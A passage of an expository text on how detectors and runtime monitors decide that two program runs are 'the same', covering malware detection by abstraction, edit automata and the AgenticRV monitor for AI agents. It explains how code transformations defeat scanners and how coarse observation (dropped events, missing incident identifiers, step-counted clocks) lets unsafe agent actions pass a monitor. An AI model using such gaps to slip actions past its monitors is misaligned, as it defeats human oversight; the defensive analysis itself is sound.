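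The detector treats the register names, the key, the addresses and lines 4 and 5 as surface variation, but not the choice of operation. Writing line 7 as r1 := r1 − (−1) would have the same effect, but the line would no longer match because its main operation would be a subtraction. The detector therefore compares code at the matched instructions and effects only in the gaps between them.

Christodorescu and colleagues wrote templates for two behaviors, the decryption loop and sending mass e-mail. Their detector caught all 21 e-mail worms they tested, seven variants each of Netsky, B[e]agle and Sober. Analyzing a worm took one to two minutes on average. The detector flagged none of 2,000 benign Windows programs, although it could not disassemble about 2 percent of them, that is, translate their machine code back into instructions.

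The researchers then inserted useless code into one B[e]agle variant and compared their detector with McAfee VirusScan, a commercial scanner. When the insertions were plain do-nothing instructions, the detector found every altered copy and the scanner found 75 percent. With operations on the stack (a working area of memory) that canceled out, the detector found 100 percent and the scanner found 25 percent. With arithmetic that canceled out, like lines 4 and 5 above, the detector found 95 percent and the scanner found 5 percent.

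The comparison shows that small changes to a program's code were enough to defeat a signature. It is weaker evidence for the new detector, since the researchers inserted the kind of code it was built to ignore. The result on benign programs is good but covers only two templates, and each added template could cause more false alarms. Even with these two, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.15 percent would have a 5 percent chance of raising no alarms in 2,000 programs. The detector was also slow. At one minute per file, it would take about a week to check 10,000 programs.

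A decryption loop is also not malicious in itself, since legitimate programs that ship compressed or encrypted may unpack themselves in much the same way. A match shows that a program has the behavior in the template, but someone still has to decide whether that behavior breaks a policy.

### Reasoning about all runs at once

Tests on a few dozen files are weak evidence about variants that nobody has tried. In 2007, Christodorescu and Jha joined Mila Dalla Preda and Saumya Debray to find out what they could prove about such detectors in advance. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* bases their framework on abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for drawing conclusions about all of a program's runs without executing them.

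The idea is to replace exact values with rougher descriptions and compute with those. Suppose a program sets x to −3 or −7, depending on its input, then sets y to x × x and divides by y. Checking that it never divides by zero requires only the signs of the numbers. Either way, x is negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so y is never zero. The same argument would work if x had a million possible negative values.

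The analysis loses some precision. If the program set y to x + 8 instead, the analysis would have to add a negative and a positive number, and the result could have any sign. It would return "unknown", although y is always positive (either 5 or 1). The analysis still never rules out something that can happen.

Two functions make this exact. The abstraction function α maps a set of concrete values to the most precise description that covers it, so α({−3, −7}) is "negative". The concretization function γ goes the other way and maps "negative" to the set of all negative numbers. For every set c and every description a, the two must satisfy

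α(c) ≤ a exactly when c ⊆ γ(a),

where ≤ means "at least as precise as". In words, a description covers a set exactly when the best description of that set is at least as precise. Mathematicians call such a pair a Galois connection.

The same method works for sets of traces, with one description standing for many possible behaviors. Every abstraction function α defines an equivalence relation in which two sets of traces count as the same if α gives them the same description. An α that discards more detail gives a coarser relation. α hides differences, as a monitor's observation function does, but the designer chooses which differences α hides.

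### The three abstractions

In the framework, a program state consists of the next command and the execution context. The context consists of the environment, which records where each variable is stored, and the memory, which records what is stored there. A trace is a sequence of states, and S(P) is the set of all finite traces of program P, including unfinished ones.

Take a toy piece of malware M with two commands, x := 5 and y := x + 1. Someone has hidden an altered version in a larger program P:

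1. z := 0
2. x := 5
3. x := x × 1
4. y := x + 1
5. print z

The pair (x, y) represents a context, with a dash for a variable that has no value yet. M's contexts are (–, –) at the start, (5, –) after its first command and (5, 6) after its second. Three abstractions, applied in order, reveal the same sequence in P.

The first, αr, selects some of P's commands and discards everything else, including variables that the selected commands do not use. Here a suitable selection is lines 2 to 4, so αr discards z.

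The next, αe, discards the commands and keeps the contexts, which are the effects on environment and memory. P becomes (–, –), (5, –), (5, –), (5, 6). This sequence doesn't show that line 3 was a multiplication.

The last, written α, discards whatever a particular transformation changes. If the transformation inserts commands that don't change the context, α can delete immediate repeats, as stuttering equivalence does. That leaves (–, –), (5, –), (5, 6), the same sequence as for M.

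P counts as infected with M if there is some selection of its commands for which

α(αe(S(M))) ⊆ α(αe(αr(S(P)))).

For a program to count as infected, every abstract behavior of the malware must occur among those of the selected part of the program. This condition is inclusion rather than equality. An infected word processor contains the virus but not the other way around, so "is infected with" is not symmetric and therefore not an equivalence relation. For a fixed piece of malware, the test still sorts all programs into two classes, infected and uninfected.

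Lines 4 and 5 of the decryption loop take r1 from 4000 to 3997 and back, which adds a new context instead of repeating an old one, so deleting repeats would not be enough. But the contexts of the unaltered loop still occur in the same order, with extra ones in between. Dalla Preda and colleagues call a transformation conservative if every context sequence of the original program is a subsequence of some context sequence of the transformed one. For these transformations they define an α that picks out the malware's sequences that occur as subsequences of the program's. A sequence of 100 contexts has up to 2¹⁰⁰ subsequences, but they don't have to be listed, because it is enough to find the malware's first context, continue from there to the second, and so on.

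Conservative transformations include inserting code with no net effect, replacing a command with an equivalent one, and shuffling code while using jumps to preserve the order of execution. They also include adding opaque predicates, which are tests whose outcome the programmer knows in advance but an analyst cannot easily work out. A sequence of conservative transformations is also conservative, so the same α handles any combination.

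Renaming variables is not conservative, because the environment records their names. Giving every program standard variable names solves this. The first variable to receive a value becomes V1, the next V2, and so on, so programs that differed only in their variable names end up with identical contexts.

Reordering independent steps is harder to handle. If one program sets a to 1 and then b to 2, and another does so in the reverse order, the contexts at the halfway point are (1, –) and (–, 2), so neither sequence contains the other. The framework can handle this if someone specifies which states of the malware matter, such as those that result from network operations, and α discards the rest. If α keeps only the first and last states, the two programs look the same. The framework can also keep only some of the malware's runs. In the journal version, Dalla Preda and colleagues give the example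 of a virus that does nothing harmful until a certain date.

Each of these choices makes the relation coarser, which can cause the detector to flag harmless programs. For example, a remote-support program may ask the user's permission before it records the screen. If αr does not select that request, what remains may match a template for spyware. This match is a false alarm if the policy forbids only recording without permission.

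### What the proofs guarantee

The framework defines two properties of a detector. Here, O(M) is the result of applying a transformation O to the malware M, where O belongs to a class of transformations that includes leaving M unchanged.

- A detector is complete for the class if it reports every program that is infected with O(M), for any O in the class. It has no misses among these variants.
- It is sound for the class if, whenever it reports a program as infected with M, the program really is infected with O(M) for some O in the class. It has no false alarms.

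Both properties are relative to the class. Any program that a sound detector reports is infected with one of the listed variants, but it is not necessarily harmful. If the class is very broad, soundness is easy to achieve but not very useful.

A detector is complete if the transformation never changes a program's abstract description. An α that gives every program the same description also meets this condition, but the resulting detector is as useless as a monitor that flags every run. Dalla Preda and colleagues found no comparable condition on α that guarantees soundness.

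The proofs also assume perfect helper analyses, which the papers call oracles. The 2005 detector needs one to extract the control-flow graph from a binary file and another to decide whether a stretch of code preserves a value. The proof for a real detector first shows that, with perfect oracles, the detector gives the same verdicts as an idealized one that works directly on traces. It then compares what the idealized detector ignores with what each transformation changes.

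If the idealized detector misses some variants, so does a real detector with imperfect oracles. But even if the idealized detector catches them all, the real one may still miss some because its disassembler makes mistakes.

The table compares the completeness results for signature matching, the 2005 detector, and an ideal detector that has access only to effects and uses the standard names.

| Transformation | Signatures | 2005 detector | Effects only |
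|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling code and linking it with jumps | no | yes | yes |
| Inserting code with no net effect | no | yes | yes |
| Renaming variables | no | yes | yes |
| Replacing commands with equivalent ones | no | no | yes |

The 2005 detector misses malware whose commands have been replaced with equivalent ones because its abstraction still preserves some of the program's actions, as it did with the decryption loop. A transformation can defeat the detector only if it replaces at least one of the malware's own commands on every path through the code. Dalla Preda and colleagues found this weakness through a proof, and the tests with inserted code could not have revealed it.

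The journal version proves that signature matching is sound for every transformation if the signature is ideal, meaning that it occurs in all infected programs and no others. This is close to true by definition. Matching is complete for exactly those transformations that leave the signature intact. A common improvement allows other commands between those of the signature, which handles inserted jumps but not the substitution of equivalent commands.

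The journal version also analyzes a detector that Johannes Kinder and colleagues published in 2005. The detector uses model checking, an automatic test of whether a system satisfies a logical formula. It turns a program into a graph with one state per instruction, and an analyst describes the malicious behavior in a logic called CTPL. A formula might require that on some path the program puts zero into a register r and later passes r to a system function. The variable r can stand for any register. Since there are finitely many registers, the checker can replace the formula with ordinary formulas, one for each register, joined by "or".

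In the framework's terms, this is nearly the reverse of αe, because the model keeps the commands and drops their effects. Dalla Preda and colleagues prove that this detector is sound in general, but complete for only some of the transformations that Christodorescu and colleagues' detector handles. The formulas in this detector can describe the order of instructions in great detail, but it has no equivalent of the check that intervening code preserves a value.

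### A named list of variations

Completeness for a class guarantees detection only of the listed variations, not of all programs with the same effect. The guarantee had practical value for the 2005 detector because malware writers commonly used the three transformations with a "yes", but attackers can also use transformations that aren't on the list. Dalla Preda and colleagues state that because malware detection is undecidable in general, for any given detector someone can design a transformation that defeats it.

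A detector can make mistakes on a combination of transformations even if it handles each one correctly alone. Suppose one abstraction handles renaming and another handles inserted code. The journal version proves that using both is complete for the combined transformation if the order of applying them doesn't matter. Soundness requires a stronger condition, roughly that one of the abstractions never makes a program appear to contain behavior it lacks. Without it, two abstractions that are each reliable alone may produce false alarms together.

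The framework also deals only with variants of known malware. Someone has to supply M, and a program that does harm in a new way matches nothing. The designer also has to supply α. Dalla Preda and colleagues hoped to derive suitable abstractions automatically, and a systematic method finds the most precise α that a given transformation leaves unchanged. This guarantees completeness for that transformation. A person still has to list the transformations and judge whether the differences they introduce are harmless under the policy.

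The method is useful to a monitor's designer because they can inspect both the list and its gaps. The proof shows a kind of variant that gets through and why, whereas a detection rate of 95 percent doesn't show which variants make up the other 5 percent.

### Learned similarity in place of a proof

Language models offer a way to recognize equivalent code without a list. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) describes a detector that retrieves known malicious functions similar to those in a suspect file. The paper's introductory example is a loop that encrypts a value and counts to 100. The altered version uses a different register, adds an instruction that does nothing, and replaces "inc", which adds one to a counter, with "add 1".

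The last change is an equivalent command in the sense of the 2007 framework, but only for a suitable observer. On Intel processors, "add" can change a status bit called the carry flag, while "inc" does not. In the example, the next instruction is a comparison that overwrites the flag, so the difference cannot affect later code. Similarly, the change of register is harmless only if the rest of the program does not depend on the old contents of either register.

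Karbab defines a valid variant through what the paper calls trace equivalence. A transformation T is valid for a program P if

for every trace τ of P there is a trace τ′ of T(P) with τ ≈ τ′,

where ≈ means that the two have the same sequence of effective state changes. This runs in one direction only. T(P) must be able to do everything P can, but it may also do other things, so by the usual definition this is trace inclusion and not equivalence. Inclusion suits malware better, for the same reason as in the 2007 framework, because a variant with an extra feature is still a variant.

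No part of AsmRAG tests this condition, however. The system relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. It works as follows:

1. A disassembler splits the file into functions. The system replaces absolute memory addresses with a placeholder and leaves everything else, including register names and constants, as it is.
2. Qwen3-Embedding, a model with 8 billion parameters, turns each function into a list of 4,096 numbers.
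3. The system discards functions that closely resemble known library code, such as standard routines for compression or printing.
4. For each remaining function, it retrieves the most similar functions from a store of malicious and benign examples, and computes the malicious share of their total similarity. If the neighbors are two malicious functions with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a benign one with 0.5, the score is 1.7 / 2.2, or 0.77. The system flags the function if the score exceeds 0.70.
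5. It reports the file as malware if it has flagged more than 15 percent of these functions.

A second language model then compares the most typical flagged function with its closest match and writes an explanation for a human analyst. Its instructions are to ignore superficial differences, such as register changes, and concentrate on the logic. These instructions are another definition of sameness, written in English.

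The 2005 detector's symbolic variables guarantee that register names make no difference. AsmRAG keeps the names because they help identify the malware's family, and relies on the embedding model to give them little weight. The model may well do so, but there is no proof. Also, "more similar than a threshold" is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive.

With a similarity threshold of 0.80, the library filter discarded nearly 9 percent of a set of malicious functions as if they were library code. At 0.95, the value Karbab chose, it discarded 0.5 percent but also removed less of the genuine library code. The overall detection score was highest at 0.95 and fell at 0.99, where too much library code remained.

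Karbab tested AsmRAG on 40,814 Windows programs, including 16,694 malware samples from 17 families. On the test portion, AsmRAG reached an F1 score of 96.0 percent. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware found. EMBER, a standard classifier that uses statistics of the whole file, reached 93.0 percent, and ResNeXt+, which treats the file as an image, 92.0 percent. AsmRAG raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of clean files, or 1,200 per 100,000.

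According to the paper, the stored examples all date from before June 2022 and the test files from June 2023 or later, so the test should measure performance on future malware. But it is doubtful that the files were split purely by date, because the test set contains almost exactly one fifth of every family, from 334 of 1,671 Virlock samples to 91 of 454 Parite samples. Splitting at fixed dates would be unlikely to produce such even proportions.

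A separate experiment is more directly relevant to equivalence. Karbab took the source code of five malware families and compiled it with two compilers at five optimization levels. Higher levels make a program faster or smaller by rearranging instructions, unrolling loops and merging functions, but should not change its behavior. For each level, Karbab removed all programs compiled at that level from the stored examples, used them as the test set, and retrained the baselines on the remaining examples.

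| Optimization level of the test programs | EMBER | ResNeXt+ | AsmRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| Moderate (O2) | 82.1 | 83.0 | 95.1 |
| Aggressive (O3) | 76.4 | 79.2 | 94.0 |
| For small size | 78.9 | 80.5 | 94.5 |

AsmRAG's F1 score fell by less than 3 points from the easiest level to the hardest, while EMBER's fell by almost 17. This is good evidence of invariance under recompilation, which replaces many commands with equivalent ones, a change the 2005 detector could not reliably handle. But the store still contained the same programs compiled at the other four levels, so the system only had to match a program to other compiled versions of itself.

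Karbab calls the experiment a test of "adversarial compilation", but compilers rewrite code to make it faster or smaller, not to evade a detector, and their rewrites follow regular patterns. The paper gives one worked example of deliberately disguised code, a sample from the Ramnit family that EMBER missed and AsmRAG caught. Karbab excluded packed files, whose real code is compressed or encrypted, and reports that the system fails on programs translated into instructions for a custom virtual machine. These programs have the same effects as before, but they no longer contain the familiar machine code that the system embeds.

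The 15 percent rule for whole files also has a weakness, because diluting malware with benign code can get it past the rule. If only a tenth of the functions that remain after filtering are malicious, and the system flags just those, the file stays below the limit. The paper claims that the rule resists dilution and that the system can detect an infected program that is 90 percent benign. That holds only if the library filter first removes enough of the benign code, and the filter recognizes only library code. The 2007 infection condition avoids this problem because αr can discard any amount of surrounding code.

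AsmRAG gives analysts written explanations they can check. For 500 malware samples, Karbab split the explanations into 2,148 separate claims and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare each one with the code. The model rated 91.1 percent of the claims as supported, 6.3 percent as partly supported and 2.6 percent as unsupported. A human expert who labeled 200 of the claims mostly agreed. Only 0.5 percent of claims about details such as registers and constants were unsupported, compared with 7.3 percent of claims about a function's role in an attack, such as how it communicates with its controller. The explanations were therefore least reliable about purpose, which analysts often need to know to decide whether two functions are the same in a way that matters.

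When an analyst confirms a detection, the system adds the function to its store of malicious examples, and any function close enough to it can then also count as malicious. The definition of sameness therefore broadens with use, without retraining. If an analyst confirms a detection by mistake, similar harmless functions may set off alarms until someone removes the entry.

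## Security monitors that may alter a program's actions

Some security monitors can change what a program does, whereas a virus scanner only gives a verdict on it. These monitors sit between the running program and the system it acts on, where they can stop the program, drop some of its actions or add new ones. They should correct bad runs and leave good runs as they were. But a monitor may slightly delay a good run or remove a redundant step, so its designer has to decide which altered runs still count as the same as the original.

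### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break the policy. In one example, the policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states:

1. In the state "no file read yet", the program may do anything. Reading a file moves the monitor to the second state.
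2. In the state "file read", the program may do anything except send a message. If it tries to, the monitor terminates it.

Schneider called these machines security automata and showed that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property forbids some bad thing from ever happening. More exactly, every run that violates it has a finite prefix (an initial stretch of the run) after which nothing the program does can put matters right. If P(σ) means that the run σ obeys the policy, then

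if P(σ) is false, σ has a finite prefix σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every run τ that begins with σ′.

"No deletion without approval" is a safety property, because a later approval does not undo the violation. "A program must eventually close every file it opens" is not a safety property, because a program with an open file can still comply by closing it. Adding a deadline can turn this second kind of rule into a safety property. For example, "nobody may wait forever for a printer" has no definite moment of violation, and changing "forever" to "more than a minute" creates one.

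A monitor that can only stop the program cannot correctly enforce the file-closing rule. When the program opens a file, the monitor can let it continue, but the program may then end with the file still open. If the monitor stops the program instead, it also prevents runs in which the program would have closed the file.

Schneider left aside mechanisms that modify a program before it runs, and noted that analyzing them would require a definition of "equivalent".

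### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave the monitor two further powers. It can suppress an action, so that the action has no effect but the program carries on, and it can insert actions that the program did not request. An edit automaton is a monitor with both powers, and it must meet two requirements:

- Soundness: every output obeys the policy.
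- Transparency: if the input already obeys the policy, the output is equivalent to it.

(Soundness here means that no violation gets through, whereas in the malware papers it meant no false alarms.) For an input σ and an output τ, the requirements are

P(τ), and if P(σ) then σ ≅ τ,

where ≅ is an equivalence relation that the designer chooses for the system. Ligatti and colleagues list three common reasons to treat two runs as equivalent. One run may contain a redundant action, such as closing a file twice. It may replace some actions with others that have the same effect, or perform independent actions in a different order. Malware writers make much the same changes to hide a program from a scanner, but here the monitor makes them.

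If σ ≅ τ, the policy must also either allow both σ and τ or forbid both. Ferrando's condition on what a monitor observes has the same form.

### What a monitor gains by ignoring delay

If even a delay counts as a change, the monitor must release each action of an acceptable run before it looks at the next one. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for a program that may attempt any sequence of actions, such a monitor can still enforce only safety properties, even with the power to suppress and insert actions. This strict standard suits interactive programs, which often need the result of one action before they can choose the next.

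A slightly looser standard, which the theory calls strict equality, requires the same actions in the same order but not at the same times. The monitor can hold actions back until the run so far complies with the policy and then release them together, much as a database commits a transaction. If every run eventually ends, this method enforces any policy that permits doing nothing and that an algorithm can check on a finished run.

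For programs that may run forever, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that edit automata enforce every renewal property that meets the same two conditions. A policy is a renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite prefixes do. The program may therefore violate the policy temporarily, as long as it always returns to compliance. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is a rule that a program must complete each transaction it starts before it begins another. Under strict equality, edit automata can enforce only the renewal properties that meet those two conditions, apart from one rare special case.

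The method does not work for the file-closing rule. A program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It closes every file, but after its first step at least one file is always open. A monitor that waited until all files were closed would hold back every action.

Many guards on AI agents must allow or block each action immediately, so they cannot hold an action back to see what follows. Ray (2026) proved in *What Can Be Enforced?* that such gates can enforce only safety properties when the actions are irreversible. For example, they cannot enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may block one that would have been confirmed. An edit automaton can hold the payment until it sees the confirmation. *Withholding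 the Completing Chunk* applies a related idea to text, with a 2026 guardrail that can withhold part of a language model's output.

### A report held for approval

Suppose an agent tries to send a report at 9:00, before its manager has approved it. The monitor holds the report until the approval arrives at 9:10, then releases it.

Without the monitor: send (9:00), approve (9:10)

With the monitor: approve (9:10), send (just after 9:10)

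Whether these two runs are the same depends on the relation:

| The relation ignores | It compares | Are the runs the same? |
|---|---|---|
| neither delay nor order | actions, order and timing | no |
| delay | actions and order | no |
| order, and therefore also delay | how often each action occurs | yes |

The delay changed the order of events by moving the message from before the approval to after it. This explains the second answer, which may be surprising because the monitor only delayed a message. If the trace recorded just the agent's own actions, it would be "send" in both cases, and ignoring delay would make the runs the same. Even then, the order would change if the agent had done something else during the delay, for example telling the client at 9:05 that the report was on its way.

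Whether the monitor is transparent depends on the policy. Under the rule "no report may go out before the manager approves it", the run without the monitor is a violation, so transparency places no condition on the output. The monitor therefore meets both requirements even under strict equality, but so would one that threw the report away. The designer also cannot use the relation that ignores order, because it would equate a violation with an acceptable run.

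Under the rule "the manager must approve every report that goes out, before or afterward", the original run complies once the approval arrives, so transparency applies. The monitor is transparent under the relation that ignores order, but not under strict equality. To satisfy strict equality, it would have to output "send" and then "approve". That means holding back the approval as well, which it cannot do if other people have already seen the approval.

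With a steady stream of reports, the looser relation makes the second rule enforceable. Suppose the agent sends report 2 before the manager has approved report 1, report 3 before report 2 is approved, and so on. As with the overlapping files, there is never a moment when the manager has approved everything sent so far. The rule is therefore not a renewal property, and no edit automaton can enforce it under strict equality. A monitor that may ignore order can enforce it by releasing each report when its own approval arrives.

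Holding a message can also disrupt the agent's work. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait to see what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is actually sent. If the agent in the example asked for the manager's approval only after the client had confirmed receiving the report, the work would stall, because the monitor would not release the report without that approval.

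### Monitors that may only add or only remove

Real monitors rarely have full control over every action. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, distinguish four kinds of action:

| Kind of action | Can the monitor add it? | Can the monitor block it? |
|---|---|---|
| controllable | yes | yes |
| insertable | yes | no |
| suppressible | no | yes |
| observable | no | no |

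An extra delay before a request is insertable, and decrypting a file is suppressible. The manager's approval should be observable, since only the manager can give it. Khoury and Hallé count sending an email as suppressible, because a monitor cannot normally write a program's messages for it. In the example, however, the monitor has kept the agent's message and can send it later, so sending it is controllable. Under strict equality, giving the monitor more control over an action never reduces the number of policies it can enforce. If every action is only observable, the monitor can enforce only the policy that allows everything.

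The framework handles add-only and remove-only monitors by changing the equivalence relation. For a monitor that may only add actions, an output counts as equivalent to the original run if it still contains all the original actions in their original order. If the program eventually ends, such a monitor can enforce the file-closing rule by adding the missing "close" actions. It can also enforce "write only to open files" by opening a closed file just before the program writes to it.

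The reverse condition applies to a monitor that may only remove actions. Its output must contain only actions from the original run, in their original order, but may omit any of them.

Both relations compare runs with the original, and neither respects the policy in the way Ligatti and colleagues require. For instance, adding a forbidden action to an acceptable run produces an "equivalent" run that is unacceptable. Only the soundness requirement prevents the monitor from outputting such a run.

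### When the relation is too coarse

Under the remove-only relation, a monitor that can suppress every action can enforce any policy that permits doing nothing, by suppressing them all. The empty output obeys the policy and counts as equivalent to every input because it results from removing actions. Khoury and Hallé prove this and take it as an argument for a stricter transparency requirement.

The add-only relation has a similar weakness. If the monitor could insert approvals, it could enforce "no report may go out before the manager approves it" by approving every report itself. Under the theory, this would be successful enforcement. The designer has to prevent this by making approval an action the monitor cannot produce.

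The danger remains even if the policy respects the relation. A monitor that only gives verdicts can safely treat all acceptable runs as the same. But if a monitor that alters runs did the same, it could replace every run with one fixed acceptable run, such as doing nothing, and still satisfy soundness, transparency and the condition on the policy. The program would then never get any work done. A monitor that alters runs therefore needs a finer relation than its policy does, one that also preserves whatever makes the program useful.

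An equivalence relation can also be too fine. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, considered tools that rewrite a program before it runs. If two programs are equivalent only when their code is identical, any rewriting of an acceptable program counts as a change. They proved that if an algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent, and the policy treats equivalent programs alike, then rewriting can enforce the policy only if a checker could enforce it by inspecting the program in advance.

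### Limits on how a monitor may repair a bad run

Transparency covers only runs that already comply with the policy, so even a well-chosen equivalence relation does not limit how the monitor changes runs that violate it. *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury) gives the example of a program that opens and closes several files correctly but leaves the last one open. The monitor could add the missing "close", or remove the last "open" and everything the program did with that file. But transparency also allows it to delete all the correct work on the other files or add unrelated actions.

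Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found this ambiguity in one of Ligatti and colleagues' own examples. The policy requires customers to pay for the apples they take, either before or after taking them. One customer takes an apple, browses without paying, then pays for two apples and takes two. The edit automaton drawn for the example issues a warning and lets the second purchase through. The automaton built by the proof's general method outputs nothing, and the definition accepts both automata.

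Khoury and Tawbi (2015), in *Equivalence-preserving corrective enforcement of security properties*, close this gap by requiring the monitor's output to be equivalent to its input even when it changes a bad run. This rule cannot be combined with the rule that equivalent runs must receive the same verdict, because then no violation could become an acceptable run. The relation must therefore link violations to their acceptable repairs. In the held-report example, the relation that ignores order does this even for the rule that approval must come first. The monitor may hold the report, since that preserves all the actions, but may not discard it.

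Other papers make the transparency requirement stricter in different ways. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) requires a compliant program to be bisimilar to its monitored version, so the monitor must also preserve the choices open to the program at each point. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) adds a requirement called eventual transparency, because the usual one does not cover systems that violate the policy. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) defines transparency as making no more changes than necessary.

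Taleb and colleagues replace the single yes-or-no relation with a ranking. Their system generates every change the monitor is allowed to make, discards the results that violate the policy, and chooses the best of the rest using a ranking that the designer supplies separately. For the held report, a designer might rank outputs by how many of the agent's actions they preserve, so holding the message would rank above deleting it. But if the report contained a price offer that expired at 9:05, deleting it might be better, and the ranking would have to account for the time.

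## Runtime monitors for AI agents and the events they discard

The theory of edit automata assumes that the sequence of actions is already available. With an AI agent, someone first has to assemble that sequence from several sources, such as the language model, the software that runs its workflow, external tools and sometimes other agents. Each monitor then receives only part of it. Ferrando presented the monitoring system AgenticRV in October 2026, along with the condition that runs that look the same to a monitor must deserve the same answer. AgenticRV makes explicit how the sequence is assembled and which part each monitor receives, so a designer can see which differences between runs a given monitor ignores.

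### From an event to a verdict

The example throughout the paper is an agent that responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, creates a checkpoint, applies a repair that may be destructive, and sends a report outside the company. An event from this agent passes through four stages:

1. An adapter, which is code attached to a workflow library or a tool connection, turns the event into a standard record with an identifier, a source, a kind, a time and some data.
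2. A projection π selects the fields that a particular monitor may receive, or discards the event.
3. An abstraction α translates those fields into the monitor's own alphabet, for example into true-or-false facts such as "approval completed". It can also discard the event.
4. The monitor updates its state and returns a verdict, which AgenticRV converts to permit, reject, inconclusive or error. If the adapter is still holding the request, a policy combines the verdicts of all monitors and allows or blocks it.

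For a run e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, the monitor receives α(π(e₁)), α(π(e₂)), …, α(π(eₙ)), minus the discarded events. Together, π and α are the monitor's observation function, and two runs count as the same if the monitor receives the same sequence for both. Each monitor has its own π and α, so two runs can be the same for one monitor and different for another.

Ferrando uses two monitors. One is built on Reelay, a tool for checking rules about time and order, and receives the action's name and a few true-or-false facts, but never a report's text. The other is a short program that receives only a report's destination and text. It checks the destination against a list of approved addresses and looks for the string "INTERNAL_API_KEY=". The Reelay monitor therefore treats two harmless reports with different wording as the same, while the program treats a report the same whether or not anyone approved it.

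Engineers usually write rules about order in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. One of Ferrando's rules amounts to

G(report → O approved).

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and O means "now or at some earlier step". The formula means that whenever the agent tries to send a report, someone must already have approved it. Reelay can also limit how old the approval can be. In the main experiment, a repair needs an approval from the last six steps and a checkpoint from the last three.

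### A clock that counts events

A limit of six steps depends on what counts as a step. Reelay's clock advances by one whenever the agent requests a tool and again when the tool finishes. Suppose that the agent runs two diagnostics between the approval and the repair:

| Event | Step, with diagnostics | Step, without diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| approval completed | 0 | 0 |
| first diagnostic requested | 1 | – |
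| first diagnostic completed | 2 | – |
| second diagnostic requested | 3 | – |
| second diagnostic completed | 4 | – |
| checkpoint requested | 5 | 1 |
| checkpoint completed | 6 | 2 |
| repair requested | 7 | 3 |

If the projection keeps every event, the approval is seven steps old when the agent requests the repair, and the monitor rejects the request. If the projection drops the diagnostics, the approval is only three steps old, and the monitor permits the same repair under the same rule. A designer might well drop the diagnostics because reading a log file changes nothing on the machine, and doing so would be harmless if the rule concerned only the order of events.

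The reverse change, sending the monitor more kinds of events, makes approvals look older and can cause false alarms. A count of steps also doesn't measure time, so an approval doesn't age if the agent waits a day without calling a tool. Ferrando chose the limits of six and three only for illustration, and notes that measuring freshness in hours or minutes requires a monitor that reads timestamps.

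### Approval for a different task

A second experiment examines the identifier that links an event to its incident. Each report needs approval for its own incident. The approvals come from the local workflow, and the reports go out through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Seven scripted sequences contained six unsafe reporting requests and two safe ones.

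| What the temporal monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| events from both sources, with incident identifiers | 0 | 0 |
| the same events without identifiers | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only, with identifiers | 0 | 2 |

Without identifiers, the monitor could not distinguish an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B from an approval and a report for A, so it allowed the unapproved report on B. With MCP events only, it received no record of any approval and blocked both legitimate reports. Both views were too coarse, and the type of missing evidence determined whether the result was a miss or a false alarm.

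Identifiers can also split up events that should be counted together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) considers rules about a total, such as a spending limit per customer. If one customer has several accounts, the monitor adds up the wrong groups of events, and keeping a longer record doesn't help.

### Attempts and effects

Suppose the agent requests a repair without approval, the monitor blocks the request, and the agent then obtains approval and asks again. If the monitor's rule is "no unapproved request ever occurs", the first request violates it permanently. A policy that blocks requests whenever the monitor is in violation will then reject every later request, including the approved one.

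Ferrando points out that the monitor is right about its rule, but that its verdict says nothing about whether the later requests are safe. The mistake is to treat a blocked repair as though it had taken place. A gate should instead consider only effects that were completed. Let u be the sequence of completed effects, x the effect now pending, and L the set of acceptable sequences. The gate allows x if

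ux ∈ L,

that is, if the completed effects followed by x would still be acceptable. A blocked request leaves u unchanged, so the agent can try again with approval. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would seem simpler, but it would also erase approvals and revocations that still matter.

An auditor may still want a record of blocked attempts, since an agent that keeps requesting forbidden repairs is concerning even if none succeeds. Two runs that differ only in a blocked attempt can then count as the same for the gate but not for the audit.

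Ferrando proves that every completed sequence of effects stays in L under four assumptions:

- Every effect passes through a point where the gate can hold it.
- The system checks and carries out effects one at a time, so that u is up to date.
- A mandatory monitor rejects every request that would take the sequence outside L, and does so before the request goes through.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the request.

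The proof is short. The empty sequence is in L, a blocked request changes nothing, and the third assumption keeps the sequence in L when a request goes through. The difficulty is in meeting the assumptions. Under a rule of one report per approval, for example, two simultaneous requests could both pass the check before either report had gone out. A tool not connected to an adapter bypasses the gate. The third assumption also depends on π and α, because the gate has to reject any request that looks the same as an unsafe one.

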